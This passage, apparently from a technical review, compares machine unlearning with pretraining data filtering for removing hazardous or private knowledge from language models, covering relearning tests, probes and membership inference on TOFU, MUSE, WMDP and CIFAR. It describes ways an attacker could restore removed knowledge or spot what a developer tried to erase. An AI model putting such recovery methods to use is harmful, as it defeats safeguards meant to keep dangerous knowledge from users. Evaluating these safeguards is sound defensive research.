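PARS resists relearning better than SAM, by about 35% for verbatim text and 10% for answers. (The paper's text gives 61% and 19%, which these scores don't support.) But after PARS, the model still answers many questions about the forgotten articles, and all three methods lower its score on retained material by about a quarter. On TOFU, the score for forgotten answers fell from 26.7 to 13.0, compared with 15.6 for the best existing method. After relearning, PARS only tied with NPO.

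Relearning scores also need to be compared with those of a retrained control. Models unlearned with two other methods reproduced more of the MUSE articles after relearning (73.2 and 78.9) than the original model had before unlearning (56.3). The extra training evidently taught those models some of the text afresh, so a high score doesn't show how much of the text had survived unlearning.

A lower score isn't always better either. On TOFU, a membership inference score that ranged from −6.3 to −1.8 for every other model fell to −104.6 with PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as a success, but a model that had never seen the text would probably assign it a higher probability. An attacker could look for such extreme scores to identify what the developer tried to remove.

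Rupa and Andy propose penalising only the direction their probe uses, which reduces the model's general ability less than penalising the whole state does. A version that covers all positions in the text lowered a new linear probe's accuracy in one middle layer to 0.548, about chance, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 0.789. Linear concept erasure left the same gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers in face templates and X-ray encoders.

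### Leaving the data out

A developer who filters hazardous text out before training avoids many of these problems. Let D′ be the filtered data. By the earlier inequality, the activations of a model trained on D′ satisfy I(Z;A|Q) ≤ I(D′;A). If D′ contains no information about the fact A, no probe can extract it and no further training can revive a trace of it. Unlearning does not give this guarantee, because it starts from weights that already depend on A.

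The guarantee requires a nearly perfect filter. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the documents that state a certain fact and misses the rest at random. If three documents state the fact, the chance of removing all of them is 97%. If 500 do, the chance is less than 1%, and five documents will remain on average. Filtering is therefore most reliable for facts that few documents state.

Other documents can also reveal a fact without stating it. Xu and Strohmer describe a recruiting model that favoured men. Removing explicit mentions of gender from the data didn't solve the problem, because details such as the name of an all-women college still revealed gender. Scientific facts are even harder to isolate, since they follow from principles that ordinary textbooks teach. An invented birth year has no such connections, which makes TOFU an easy case for filtering.

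The retrained networks in the unlearning studies were trained on filtered data, so they show what to expect from filtering. They never predict the removed class, yet a probe with labelled examples can identify it 45% to 85% of the time on the CIFAR datasets. A language model trained without text on dangerous pathogens would probably still represent many of the relevant concepts, because it would have learned them from general biology. Similarly, a model of genetic sequences trained without dangerous viruses would have features learned from harmless relatives, and a probe might use them to recognise the missing viruses. Such a result would show that the model had learned features that transfer, not that the filter had failed. Those features could also make the missing material easier to learn later.

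How much easier recovery is depends on what is missing. In the relearning test by Yong and colleagues, the retrained networks took longer to recover the class than the networks treated with SSD, and three of the ten retrained networks never recovered it. That favours filtering over SSD, but the networks saw only five images, and someone trying to restore hazardous knowledge might have far more material.

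An audit of a filtered language model therefore needs at least two comparisons. An unfiltered model trained in the same way shows how much the filter removed, and an untrained network shows how much a probe can get from the wording of the questions alone. For TOFU, the first comparison takes little compute, because developers train the model on the invented authors in a short final round that they can skip. WMDP tests knowledge that a model picks up throughout pretraining, so the same comparison requires training a second model from scratch.

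Data filtering also doesn't protect against hazardous text in a prompt. The injectivity theorem doesn't depend on what the training data contained, so if a user pastes in a dangerous document, the model's states hold everything the document reveals. A model that never learned this information in training can still read it from the prompt.
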